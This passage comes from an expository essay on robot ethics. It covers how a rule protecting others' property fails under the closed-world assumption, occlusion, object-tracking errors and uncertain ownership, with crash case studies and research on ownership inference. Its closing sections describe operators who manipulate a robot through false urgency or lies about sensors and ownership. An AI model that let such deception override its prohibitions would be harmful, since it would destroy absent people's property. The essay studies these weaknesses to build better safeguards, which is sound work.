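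The rule relies on the closed-world assumption, under which a system treats as false anything it can't prove from its knowledge base. Ray Reiter described the assumption for databases in 1978. If an airline's database lists no flight from Boston to Oslo, a travel agent can conclude that the airline doesn't fly there. The assumption also saves storage. To record where three towers stand on a floor of 100 squares, M1 needs only three facts under the assumption, but would otherwise need another 297 about where each tower is not.

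The closed-world assumption treats anything missing from the knowledge base as false. This works for the travel agent because the airline enters every flight it operates, but the robot's knowledge base includes only the towers its camera can see. The strict default of Bringsjord and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because a robot that must prove its path is clear can use the same assumption to prove it, even if an unseen tower is in the way.

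*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) describes the same difficulty for a program that monitors other robots. In its example, three robots move between six offices, and a norm forbids them to enter an office that another robot occupies. The monitor has cameras in only some of the corridors. At the first step, one robot leaves office A through a corridor with a camera, while the other two enter A through corridors without one. These two break the norm, since A was occupied when they set off, but the monitor detects no violation.

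Criado and Such therefore have the monitor drop the closed-world assumption. It records which facts are known to be true and which are known to be false, and treats the rest as unknown. It can then infer some of what it did not observe. If a camera shows a robot leaving A at the second step, and that robot began in office E, it must have entered A in between. M1 could make similar inferences from a shadow on the floor or a red reflection in the green cans.

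Marking facts as unknown isn't enough to save the red tower; the rule for moving has to change too. Under M1's default, which Criado and Such also use, an action is allowed unless a rule forbids it. M1 would therefore still go straight if the presence of a protected tower in its path were marked as unknown.

### Knowing that the path is clear

Let P stand for "a protected tower is in the path". The old rule lets M1 go straight if it doesn't know P. The repaired rule requires M1 to know that P is false:

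permitted(go_straight) ← Knows(¬P)

The two rules differ only when M1 has no information either way:

| What M1 knows | Old rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| A protected tower is in the path. | Refuse | Refuse |
| No protected tower is in the path. | Go | Go |
| Neither | Go | Look first, or refuse |

The NAO robot at the edge of the table was in the third row when it first received the order to walk forward.

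Robert Moore worked out in the 1980s how to express such knowledge in the situation calculus. A robot's information usually fits several situations, and the robot knows a statement if the statement is true in all of them:

Knows(φ, s) ↔ ∀s′ (K(s′, s) → φ(s′))

K(s′, s) means that the robot, in situation s, cannot rule out that it is in s′. Suppose M1 cannot tell whether the space behind the green tower is empty, holds the operator's blue tower, or holds Dana's red tower. P is true only if the red tower is there, so M1 knows neither P nor ¬P.

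Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque added a successor-state axiom for knowledge in 1993. In a slightly later notation, it is:

K(s″, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃s′ (K(s′, s) ∧ s″ = do(a, s′) ∧ result(a, s′) = result(a, s))

The last part compares sensor readings. When M1 looks behind the green tower, it discards every arrangement that would have given a different reading. If the camera shows bare floor, only the first arrangement remains, and M1 knows that no protected tower is in the path. An ordinary movement gives no reading, so M1 keeps all three arrangements and updates each one for the movement.

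With this axiom, M1 can derive that after looking it will know whether P is true, so it can plan to look and then follow one of two branches, depending on the answer. The axiom also carries knowledge forward, so if M1 sees that the floor is bare and then turns left, it still knows that the floor is bare. This knowledge is reliable only if M1 accounts for everything that happens in the room. If Dana puts a second tower behind the green one while M1 is facing the other way, M1 will "know" something false. A robot that shares a room with people needs to let such knowledge expire, and its designers have to decide how soon.

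M1 doesn't need information about the whole room. In the idealised three-tower example, a falling tower reaches 36 cm. M1 can ignore whatever the green tower hides further back if its knowledge base records the 36 cm beyond that tower as empty and its path stops short of them. If an unknown object stands within the 36 cm, M1 has to consider what that object might hit in turn.

Many mobile robots already keep a map that can distinguish empty space from space they have not observed. An occupancy grid, which Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes introduced in 1985, divides the surroundings into cells and records how likely each is to be occupied. A cell that no sensor has covered can be left "unknown" instead of being treated as empty. However, the ethical rule does not receive this information if the software passes it only a list of detected objects.

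Scherl and Levesque's axiom treats sensors as accurate, but real cameras miss things, and a robot can almost never rule out every arrangement in which something is hidden. If the repaired rule required M1 to be certain, M1 would refuse most orders. In 1999, Fahiem Bacchus, Joseph Halpern and Levesque extended the situation calculus to noisy sensors by giving each possible situation a weight, so that a robot could calculate how likely a statement is.

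### Pushing, looking or refusing

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that Dana's tower stands behind the green one. M1 can drive to one side and see 80% of the hidden space. If Dana's tower is there, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the hidden space, and the camera never misses a tower in view.

If M1 looks, it finds the tower with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The tower is there but M1 misses it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and there is no tower with probability 0.8. M1 therefore finds nothing with probability 0.84. If it finds nothing, the probability that the tower is there falls from 0.2 to 0.04/0.84, or about 0.048, a reduction of about three quarters.

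To choose an action, M1 also needs penalties. Suppose the penalty is 100 for destroying Dana's tower, 10 for refusing the order and 2 for looking. If M1 looks and finds the tower, it refuses. Otherwise it pushes.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Push at once | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Refuse | 10 |
| Look first | 2 + 0.16 × 10 + 0.04 × 100 = 7.6 |

Looking first is M1's best option, but refusing straight away would be better if the look covered less than two thirds of the hidden space. Refusing would also be better if the penalty for destroying the tower were above 160, because the expected loss from the remaining 0.048 risk would then be too large.

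If a second look from the other side costs another 2 and covers 80% of the space that M1 still hasn't seen, the expected cost of the whole plan falls to 6.4. If both looks find nothing, the risk is about 0.0099 and pushing has an expected cost of about 1, so a third look at a cost of 2 isn't worthwhile.

A designer could instead forbid any action with more than, say, a 1% chance of destroying someone else's property, however much refusing would inconvenience the operator. M1 would then have to look twice before pushing, or once if the limit were 5%. The choice between a limit and weighing losses matters when M1 can't look, perhaps because a wall blocks the way round. Suppose the operator is in a hurry and refusing counts as a loss of 30. If M1 weighs losses, it will push and accept a one-in-five chance of destroying Dana's tower, because the expected loss from pushing is only 20. An operator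 who wanted the tower down would only have to convince M1 that the job was urgent.

A limit also has faults. If it applies to single actions, it lets risk build up, since 20 pushes at 1% each have about an 18% chance of destroying at least one tower. And in an emergency, M1 would leave someone without help because of a 2% risk to some cans. A sensible combination is to discard the actions that exceed the limit, weigh costs among the rest, and let the emergency exception lift the limit. This keeps the operator from using the costs to get around the prohibition, although someone still has to choose the limit.

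The calculation treats looking as safe, but M1 has to drive somewhere to look, and that movement needs a clear path too. In robotics, choosing movements for what they reveal is called active perception, a term Ruzena Bajcsy popularized in the 1980s. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist can often do this easily by leaning over the green tower, but a delivery robot at the corner of a building has to move part of itself into the space it can't see.

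### Estimating what is hidden

If M1 had worked in hundreds of similar rooms, it could estimate the 0.2 by counting how often one tower had stood behind another. In a new room, a robot could get an estimate from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. People are good at guessing where hidden objects are. For example, they expect a light switch beside a door even when a wardrobe covers the spot.

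*SceneFunRI* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can infer the location of a part they cannot see. Its 855 tasks were built from scans of 230 indoor scenes. Each task pairs a photograph with an instruction, such as to open the bedside table on the right side of the bed, and the part the robot would have to use is completely out of sight. The model has to draw a box where it thinks the part is. The answer counts as correct if the box contains the whole part and covers less than a quarter of the image.

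The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 15.2% right, compared with 66.4% for people. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a small box close to the target scores nothing. Gemini's boxes were about twice as far off as the human ones. Prompting models to reason step by step raised the score of one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 8.0% to 16.8%, but slightly lowered that of Gemma 3 27B. Chen and colleagues did not test any flagship models from the largest laboratories, which may do much better.

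Even a model with a perfect score might still be unable to answer M1's question. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks in which the visible scene gives enough information to locate the hidden part, and the model can assume that the part exists. M1 has to judge whether anything is there at all, and it can't tell from the front of a green tower. The right answer is a probability, which this test doesn't require.

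M1's task is easier if a little of the red tower sticks out. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, tested 22 vision-language models on 4,588 questions about partly hidden objects. They placed computer-generated objects in real photographs, so they knew exactly what each one covered. Many of the models did about as well as random guessing when asked only whether something partly hid a given object. Other questions were about the hidden part, such as how many tyres a partly covered truck has. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall but scored well below the human average, which came from three volunteers who each answered 500 questions. Larger models and longer reasoning helped, but only up to a point.

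These models date from mid-2025, so the scores are probably out of date, but it is still worth checking newer models for this type of mistake. Liu and colleagues found that most models reported a hidden part only when the evidence was overwhelming. A robot that used such a model would have something like the closed-world assumption in its vision system, even if its programmers had removed the assumption from the rules.

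### Remembering what went out of view

If M1 saw the red tower on its way into the room, it doesn't have to guess, but it needs to keep the tower in its knowledge base after the green tower hides it. Psychologists use the term "object permanence" for the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight.

Programmers can build object permanence into a system. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) describes ADEPT, a 2019 system that maintains a set of objects with probable states and keeps updating them while something blocks the view. The video world models that some robots now use for prediction have no such set, and the paper examines whether they acquire permanence as a by-product of training. It cites TCOW, a 2023 study that followed objects through containers and behind obstacles and found that video models of that time were far from having permanence.

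Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, try to teach object permanence directly. They generated 1.5 million training samples from 150 hand-designed types of computer-animated scene and fine-tuned a video model on them. They also had people rate the videos that 14 models produced for 300 test questions, and they report that theirs was the best of its kind. The ratings are Elo scores, which only rank models against each other, so the best-ranked model could still lose track of objects too often for a robot that has to obey a prohibition.

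A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can happen when a machine loses track of a person. A Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped briefly, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause and filed Exponent's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The car had first detected the woman 38 seconds before it hit her, and had correctly identified her as a pedestrian. After the Nissan struck her, the Cruise car tracked her only intermittently. Just before the second impact, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. Using this poor tracking data, the collision software placed her at the side of the car when she was in front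 of it, and therefore classed the crash as a side impact.

That classification determined what the car did next. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between staying put and pulling over based on where the impact occurred, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. After a side impact, the car was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept it from recognising this, so it drove on. One of its cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

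As in M1's case, the software applied its rule to a false description of the scene. The car also handled uncertainty differently after the impact. Before the impact, the software braked for an unidentified object in the lane in case it was a person. Afterwards, it acted on a definite but wrong location when it should have recorded the location as "unknown". Under a rule like the repaired one for M1, the car could have moved only if its software had established that nobody was underneath.

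Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, writes that the car behaved as though it had forgotten the pedestrian, and that after such a crash it should have needed at least approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving. Waiting for the staff to look would have caused little delay, since they were connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact. But the car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

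Exponent concluded that the car's initial collision with her may have been unavoidable. Koopman, using figures from Exponent's own report, says the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, about 21.5 feet ahead. By a rough calculation, the margin was narrow. At 18.4 mph, a car that brakes hard on a dry road, at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, needs about 19.5 feet to stop if it responds in 0.2 seconds and about 22 feet if it responds in 0.3 seconds.

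Better tracking or a correct map might have prevented the dragging, and the crash doesn't show that better rules alone would have. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that with the update the car would have stayed where it was. It is unclear from the recall report whether the update changed how the software located a person or how it responded when it couldn't locate one. Cruise's claim was never tested in driverless service on public roads, since the company had ceased operations, as the US road safety regulator noted when it closed its inquiry (NHTSA, 2025).

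### Assuming that someone is there

A robot's memory does not help with a person who was never in view. At a blind corner or beside a row of parked cars, a driverless car has to assume something about who might appear, and under the closed-world assumption it would assume that nobody will.

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that define when an automated car is to blame for a crash. One rule requires caution where visibility is limited. The car has to allow for road users it can't see, but only those who behave within reasonable limits, such as a maximum speed. In 2018 Piotr Orzechowski, Annika Meyer and Martin Lauer described a geometric way to do this. Their method assumes there is traffic just beyond the sensors' view and calculates everywhere it could go, so that the car can keep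 a safe way to stop.

The result depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. In another invented example, a child steps out from between parked cars, 1.5 metres from the path of a driverless car. The car starts to brake after 0.2 seconds, then slows by 8 metres per second every second. If the child walks at 1.5 metres per second, the car has one second to stop, so it can safely pass at up to 6.4 metres per second, or about 14 mph. If the child runs at 3 metres per second, the car has half a second, and its safe speed drops to about 5 mph. A car that allowed for running children beside every parked vehicle would be very safe but would hold up traffic along the whole street. One that allowed for them only near schools would need data on where the schools are and when children arrive.

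On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed the road quickly through the gap in the queue. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight, when she had already crossed most of the way in front of it from the left.

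The car hit her about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, where the limit was 25 mph. It was therefore within the posted limit, and a rule against exceeding that limit would not have prevented the collision. A robot that obeyed only the posted limits would treat the road 40 feet beyond the sign as less dangerous, although the same children use it.

NHTSA (2026) opened its own inquiry into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution", given the nearby school, the time of day and the children around. In its notice, dated five days after the crash, NHTSA wrote that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV; the NTSB later described a queue instead. Waymo said that its system detected the child and slowed the car, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

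The case is weaker evidence about rules than the Cruise crash. The NTSB's account doesn't include when the car first detected the girl or what its software assumed about hidden pedestrians, and the agency had not determined a probable cause. Waymo's car may have allowed for a hidden child but still been going too fast for one who ran, or it may have made no allowance at all. Perhaps no reasonable speed would have been slow enough. Her position at the right headlight suggests that she might have got across if the car had arrived slightly later, but in another case the same delay could cause a collision with a different child.

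M1 could make the corresponding assumption that a protected tower stands behind every tower it can't see around. It would then not push the green tower until it had looked behind it, as the repaired rule already requires. The assumption is less of a drawback for M1 than for a car, because the towers don't move and M1 can take as long as it needs to drive round them.

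## Which object it is, and whose

Suppose M1 drives round the green tower and finds a stack of red cans behind it. To apply the prohibition, M1 has to determine whether this is the tower its knowledge base calls "red", and who owns that tower. Briggs's robot determines both by colour. This shortcut fails if two towers look alike, if a tower changes owner, or if somebody lies about one.

### Keeping a name on the right tower

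The name "red" in M1's knowledge base is only a symbol, and something has to connect it with a patch of colour in the camera image. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, defined anchoring as connecting each symbol with the percepts of the object it stands for and keeping that connection correct over time. A percept is what the sensors deliver about one object, such as a red shape two metres ahead. The paper divides anchoring into three functions called find, track and reacquire. M1 finds the red tower when it first matches the name to a percept, tracks it while it stays in view, and reacquires it when the tower comes back into view after a gap.

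An anchor holds the connection. *Symbolic Learning and Reasoning with Noisy Data for Probabilistic Anchoring* (2020) defines it as a data structure with a unique name, such as mug-1, that stores the sensor data and symbolic descriptions of one object at a given time. A separate relation links each predicate to the measurements that fit it, so "red" covers a certain range of colour readings. No range of readings fits "Dana owns it", so M1 can only attach that fact to the name. If the name ends up on another tower, M1 will treat that tower as Dana's.

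Suppose the room has two red towers of the same height. Dana's, which M1 calls red-1, stands on the left, and the operator's, red-2, stands on the right. While M1 is busy at the other end of the room, the operator swaps them. M1 turns back, sees a red tower in each of the old places, and gives each the name of the tower that stood there before. The operator then orders M1 to knock down the tower on the right. M1 looks up red-2, finds that the operator owns it, and destroys Dana's tower. The error is that M1 gave each tower the other's name. The prohibition and the effect rule are both correct, the camera detected both towers, and Dana does own red-1.

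People face the same difficulty with look-alike objects, such as several glasses on the counter at a party. Santore and Shapiro (2004), in *Identifying Perceptually Indistinguishable Objects*, asked people to count identical glasses and robots, and to follow a robot guide through virtual rooms that contained identical robots. Telling two objects apart was easy when both were in view. Recognising one again was easy if it looked unique, couldn't move, or had stayed in view the whole time. None of this helps M1 after the swap, because the towers look the same, people can move them, and M1 looked away. M1 went by location, which is reliable for houses and trees but not for stacks of cans. M1 was less cautious than one participant, who said "I think this is the one" after briefly losing the guide.

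Anchoring can go wrong in less devious ways. Mininger and Laird (2019), in *Using Domain Knowledge to Correct Anchoring Errors in a Cognitive Architecture*, list five types of error. Each could affect the soda-can room:

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False anchor (a name for something that isn't there) | M1 takes a red reflection for Dana's tower. | It refuses to cross an empty floor. |
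| Missing anchor (no name for a known object) | The green tower hides the red one, and M1 drops its entry. | It drives through both. |
| Misidentified anchor (a new name for a known object) | M1 loses track of Dana's tower and later enters it as tower-7. | Tower-7 has no recorded owner, so M1 may destroy it. |
| Merged anchor (one name for several objects) | Dana's tower touches the operator's, and M1 stores the two as one tower of the operator's. | It may knock down both. |
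| Fragmented anchor (several names for one object) | M1 stores the top and bottom of Dana's tower as two objects. | The prohibition protects only the part that kept the old name. |

In the Tower-7 example, a tracking error is enough to remove the protection from Dana's tower, even though M1 has no false belief about who owns it. The prohibition applies only to objects with a recorded owner.

Mininger and Laird's robot catches many such errors by keeping two sets of anchors, one for what it currently perceives and one for what it believes. In their tabletop setup, it looks for an explanation when an object has appeared, disappeared, moved more than 2 cm, or changed in volume by more than a fifth. It assumes that objects can hide one another but don't vanish, jump from place to place, merge or split. M1 could use this method to infer that tower-7 is probably the red tower, which disappeared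 from the same spot a moment earlier. *Maintaining a Reliable World Model using Action-aware Perceptual Anchoring* (Liang, Choi and Kwok, 2021) also applies built-in assumptions to an object detector's output to track objects that go out of view. On 1,371 videos, its method located a target object better than earlier models did.

A check like Mininger and Laird's would miss the swapped towers. M1 sees two red towers of the right size in the right places, which matches what it believes, so it has nothing to explain. In tests by Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues, a mobile robot with a colour camera planned what to look at next after an anchoring failure. M1 could inspect the cans for a dent it remembers, but only if it suspected that something was wrong.

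Dana could solve the problem by labeling her tower with her name, which would make it look unique. Without a label, M1 should become less sure of its names whenever it looks away. If it puts the chance of a swap at 0.1, the tower it calls red-2 has a 0.1 chance of being Dana's, and M1 needs a way to use such probabilities.

### Working out the owner

Tan and colleagues built their system around the probability that a particular person owns a particular object. Their robot stores this probability for every object and every known person. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because two people may own it jointly and each have a probability close to 1.

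Some of these numbers come from people who claim an object. For the rest, the robot compares unclaimed objects with claimed ones by position, colour and how recently each person handled them, assuming that similar objects tend to have the same owner. In the 20-block simulation, where three people owned five blocks each, the robot learned who owned half of the blocks and then predicted the owners of the other half. Averaged over 100 trials, its accuracy was 90.4%, but its F1 score, which falls when a system misses true owners or names false ones, was only 0.757. The simulation also made prediction fairly easy, and the clues would be weaker on a shared desk. Colour was random, but each person's blocks lay close together, and owners handled their blocks about every 10 seconds, while everybody else handled them about every 1,000 seconds.

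As well as learning who owns what, the robot learns rules about ownership. Each time a person forbids or allows an action on an object, the robot stores this as an example. If its rules don't explain a prohibition, it starts with a ban on the action for all objects, then adds conditions until the rule covers the new example but as few permitted objects as possible. If a permission contradicts a rule, it adds an exception to the rule. In a video demonstration on a Baxter robot, a user forbade the robot to pick up one of his blocks, gave it two more examples of owned blocks that it must not pick up, and then allowed it to pick up a block without an owner. The robot formed the rule that it must not pick up anything that belongs to someone, and it refused to pick up another of the user's blocks.

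The accuracy of the learned rules fell from 99.5% to 88.9% when the robot was only 40% to 80% sure of each ownership relation, and to 76.1% when it also had permissions for only a quarter of the blocks.

A reprimand can carry several pieces of information. If a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!", the robot learns that Casey owns the mug, that it must not pick the mug up, and that the ownership is the reason. If the person says only "Don't throw that away", the robot has to work out the reason itself. It does so with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after an observation:

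P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot has a rule against throwing away owned objects and assigns a 0.3 probability to somebody owning a particular can. If nobody owns it, there is still a 0.1 chance that throwing it away is forbidden for another reason, perhaps because someone is collecting cans for recycling.

1. If the can has an owner, the rule forbids throwing it away, so P(forbidden | owned) = 1.
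2. The total probability of a prohibition is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.
3. After the reprimand, the probability that the can has an owner is 0.3/0.37, or about 0.81.

The result depends heavily on the other possible reasons. If their chance were 0.5, the total would be 0.65 and the probability of an owner would rise only to about 0.46. If the robot had no other rule against throwing things away, it would become certain that the can has an owner, which is too confident because a person may have a reason that the robot's rules don't cover.

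Tan and colleagues recognized that when someone forbids their robot to throw away an object it thinks nobody owns, the robot can conclude either that the object has an owner or that its own rules are incomplete. If more than 10% of the instructions it has received conflict with its rules, the robot looks for new rules. Otherwise, it keeps the rules and revises its beliefs about owners. They call this a heuristic and used it because they had no principled way to say in advance how likely each possible rule is.

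The earlier result of 6.32 mistakes, against 15 for a robot that allowed everything, comes from a task in which the robot threw blocks away while it learned which ones to leave alone. After each mistake, it received the correct permission, along with the true owners if a relevant rule mentioned ownership. When it had to collect the blocks instead, it made 6.30 mistakes, against 8.75. This is fast learning from 20 examples, but a correction after the mistake would be too late to save a real object that the robot had shredded.

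The collecting task also shows that a robot can follow its rules well and still know little about who owns what. At the end, the robot's rules were 97.5% accurate, but its ownership beliefs were only 34.4% accurate. Only one person's ownership mattered to the rules for that task, so nobody told the robot what other people owned. The robot would be badly prepared for a new rule that protected everyone's property.

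### How sure is sure enough

Tan and colleagues let the user set the obedience threshold, the probability above which the robot follows a rule. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot would leave the can from the example above alone after the reprimand, but it would throw away the wallet that has a 0.75 chance of being Alexis's.

One way to set the threshold is to compare expected losses. With the penalties used earlier for the hidden tower, 100 for destroying Dana's tower and 10 for refusing an order, M1 should refuse if 100p is larger than 10, where p is the probability that the tower is hers. The threshold is therefore 0.1. It would be 0.01 for an irreplaceable photograph with a penalty of 1,000, and about 0.83 for an empty can with a penalty of 12. A single threshold for all objects, which is all that Tan and colleagues describe, would either put photographs at risk or make M1 refuse to clear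 away empty cans when it should.

M1 also has to apply the threshold to the probability that anyone other than the operator owns the tower, because the prohibition doesn't depend on which other person owns it. If three absent people each have an independent 0.3 chance of owning it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. A robot that checked only the most likely owner would use 0.3 and badly underestimate the risk.

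### Asking the household

When the probability is neither high nor low, the robot can ask. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) built a system called COIN that decides which objects to ask about. They tested it in a simulated home with 34 objects and a family of three: Bob, an office worker; Mary, a homemaker; and their son Tom, an elementary school student.

For each object, COIN gives a language model (GPT-4o, from 2024) the family members' roles and occupations, a summary of who has used the object and how, and a list of nearby and similar-looking objects with their owners where known. The model returns an ownership score between 0 and 1 for each person. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so the model can name joint owners. It can also infer that a laptop is probably Bob's even if Tom was the last to use it.

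A score of 0.9 from a language model doesn't mean that it is right nine times out of ten. COIN therefore uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into a set of plausible answers with a known error rate. It works in three steps:

1. COIN takes objects whose owners it knows and gives each an error score, which is 1 minus the highest score that the model gave to any true owner.
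2. It finds a value q that about 80% of these error scores don't exceed. With nine objects, q is the eighth-smallest error score.
3. For a new object, everyone with a score of at least 1 − q counts as a plausible owner. If q is 0.4, that means everyone who scores 0.6 or more.

For each object, COIN then calculates its uncertainty about ownership as 1 minus the average score of the plausible owners. It asks about the object with the highest uncertainty, naming the one or two most likely owners and offering "someone else" as another option. After each answer, COIN re-estimates the owners of the remaining objects, and it stops once it is confident about all of them.

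Hashimoto and colleagues state that the set of plausible owners contains all the true owners with a probability of at least 80%. Their method supports only the weaker claim that the set contains at least one of them, because the error score uses only the true owner with the highest score. Suppose Mary and Tom own a cup together, and the model gives Mary 0.9 and Tom 0.3. The error score is only 0.1, but with a cut-off of 0.6, the set includes Mary and not Tom. If the model scored the second owner of every shared object this low, the guarantee for one owner would still hold, but the set would always leave out a co-owner.

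This is the dangerous kind of mistake for M1, because the operator could have a jointly owned tower destroyed without Dana's consent. A simple fix is to use the lowest score among the true owners in step 1. The cup's error score then becomes 0.7, and after recalibration there is at least an 80% probability that the set contains every owner of a new object. The sets would also get larger, so COIN would probably have to ask more questions.

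Even the repaired guarantee would hold only on average, over objects like those in the calibration data. The robot could meet it while often being wrong about towers, if it were nearly always right about toothbrushes. An operator who wants Dana's tower gone also doesn't pick objects at random, and could pick those that the robot gets wrong.

COIN named exactly the right set of owners in 98.8% of cases, averaged over ten trials. It made no mistakes about objects that several owners used about equally often. Among objects that people sometimes borrowed, it never named a false owner, but judging by its scores, it left out one of two joint owners in about two of 150 cases. But it relied heavily on questions, asking 28.4 on average, enough for five out of six objects. Without questions, it got 57.4% right, slightly worse than naming the last person to use the object (58.8%) and clearly worse than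 naming the person who used it most (64.7%).

The language model still helped somewhat. If every question had settled one object and COIN had been right about 57.4% of the rest, its total would have been about 93%. But the objects it didn't ask about were presumably the easier ones. COIN also needed more questions when it lacked the family members' backgrounds (33.3) or the usage history (32.5).

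In one example from Hashimoto and colleagues, COIN was initially undecided between Tom and Mary as the owner of Tom's cup, then wrongly assigned it to Mary. The model uses its estimates about related objects as evidence, so one wrong estimate can support another, and the estimates can be consistent with each other but false. Tan and colleagues guarded against a similar loop by never using owners inferred from the robot's rules as input to the part that predicts owners from appearance and position.

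COIN also assumes that every possible owner is on its list. Under its instructions, the language model should normally mark all the listed candidates as non-owners if a person names an owner who isn't listed. If M1 asked whose the red tower was and heard "Dana's", and Dana wasn't a member of the household, it could record that nobody owns the tower. Under the prohibition, a tower without an owner isn't property, so a true answer would have removed the tower's protection. A fourth entry for "someone else" would prevent this, and M1 wouldn't need Dana's name.

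### Watching who uses what

Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, try to have a robot work out who owns an object without asking people, because questions are a burden. Their robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, patrols an office and records who does what with which object, where and when. When someone asks whose mug it is, the robot retrieves these records, and a language model decides whether the mug belongs to a particular person, is shared, or has an unknown owner. Drinking from a mug is treated as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it, and standing next to it as weak evidence. The robot doesn't store the decision as a permanent fact, so its answer can change as it sees more.

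A prohibition works better when "unknown" is a possible answer, provided that M1 responds by waiting or asking. If M1 treated an unknown owner as no owner, it would be making the closed-world assumption again.

COOL answered every ownership question correctly when given an accurate memory of a made-up day at the office. It answered 84.3% of 30 ownership questions correctly on three hours of sitcom footage, where it had to recognise the people and objects itself. Huber and colleagues then deliberately degraded its observations. It still got 81.5% right with 40% of detections missing, but accuracy fell to about 50% when they swapped identities at a rate of 50%.

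The two questions M1 has to answer, which object it is and whose, are connected because records of who drank from which mug are useful only if the robot recognises the same mug and the same person from one day to the next. If it mistakes two mugs for one, it treats two people's habits as evidence about a single mug, and more observation won't fix that.

In the real office, the robot had to go to a named person's belongings among similar-looking ones, and it succeeded in nine out of ten runs. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would extend from about 55% to nearly 100%. The test also took place in only one office. A mistake there only sent the robot to the wrong backpack, but the same error rate would be much less acceptable if the robot were about to throw the backpack away.

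Using an object isn't the same as owning it, so a robot that infers ownership from use can overlook owners who are away. Dana is absent, so the robot never sees her touch her tower. COOL treats repeated, direct handling by one person as strong evidence of ownership. If the operator moves the tower every day for a week, the robot could record the operator as its owner, even if the operator never lies. Tan and colleagues' predictor has the same weakness, since recent handling is one of its clues.

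A robot may also have to infer ownership from an order that doesn't mention it. Briggs and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a robot for one more plank for the floor, and the robot leaves the house and tears a board off the neighbour's fence. They add that if the contractor had asked for a plank from the fence next door, the robot could have assumed that it had consent. That seems too generous, because the robot needs the neighbour's consent, which the contractor may not have.

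### Believing the operator

Briggs devotes the second half of the soda-can example to what people tell the robot. The first version with natural language, GI-1 (for "gullible idiot"), accepts everything the operator says as true. This assumption is normal in systems that take spoken orders, because someone booking a flight has no reason to lie to the booking system. GI-1 refuses to knock down the red tower and also refuses the order to go straight, since its programmers have by now added line 5. Then the operator tells it that its sensor is broken and that the tower ahead is really green, and GI-1 drives through the tower.

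Its successor, GI-2, can test its own sensors and relies on them over the operator's word. It replies that its sensors are working and the operator must be mistaken. The operator then says that the owner gave the red tower away just before the experiment, and GI-2 drives through it too.

GI-1 was misled by a lie about a tower's identity, and GI-2 by a lie about a tower's owner. Better cameras help with the first lie, because the robot can check a tower's colour for itself, but not with the second, because a tower looks the same after its owner gives it away. The robot has to judge ownership from what people say, from records, or from indirect evidence such as who uses what.

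Briggs's third robot, GI/PS-1 ("PS" stands for "paranoid skeptic"), believes the operator until it receives an unethical order, then believes nothing the operator says. None of the tricks work on it. But ordinary users complain that it becomes useless, because someone who has merely forgotten which tower is which can't convince it that the order was a mistake.

So the robot has to tell a mistake from bad intent. Briggs lists three things it would need to establish:

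- The operator knows that knocking down other people's towers is wrong.
- The operator realises that the order will destroy such a tower.
- Knowing both, the operator still wants the robot to carry it out.

Briggs suggests that the robot could find out by objecting. In the sample dialogue, the operator orders the robot to knock down the red tower, and it answers that it is unethical to destroy towers that belong to others. The operator then tells it to go straight. The robot points out that going straight would knock down the red tower, and the operator says, "Oh, right. Sorry..."

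An apology does not prove innocence, since a liar who has been caught would apologise too. Briggs notes that the robot has to judge whether a person is trustworthy from what that same person says. The objection is also useful because the operator then knows the rule and the consequence, so ignorance is no longer a good explanation if they repeat the order a minute later. Briggs also proposes that the robot keep a measure of its trust in each operator, lower it when the operator is to blame for a violation, and use it to decide how hard to look for tricks.

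Doctors face a similar problem when patients ask for painkillers, because the patient may be in pain, misinformed or addicted. Briggs cites Bridewell and Isaac, who analysed such conversations and proposed that the listener form several hypotheses about the speaker, such as ignorance or ill intent, and test them against what the speaker says next.

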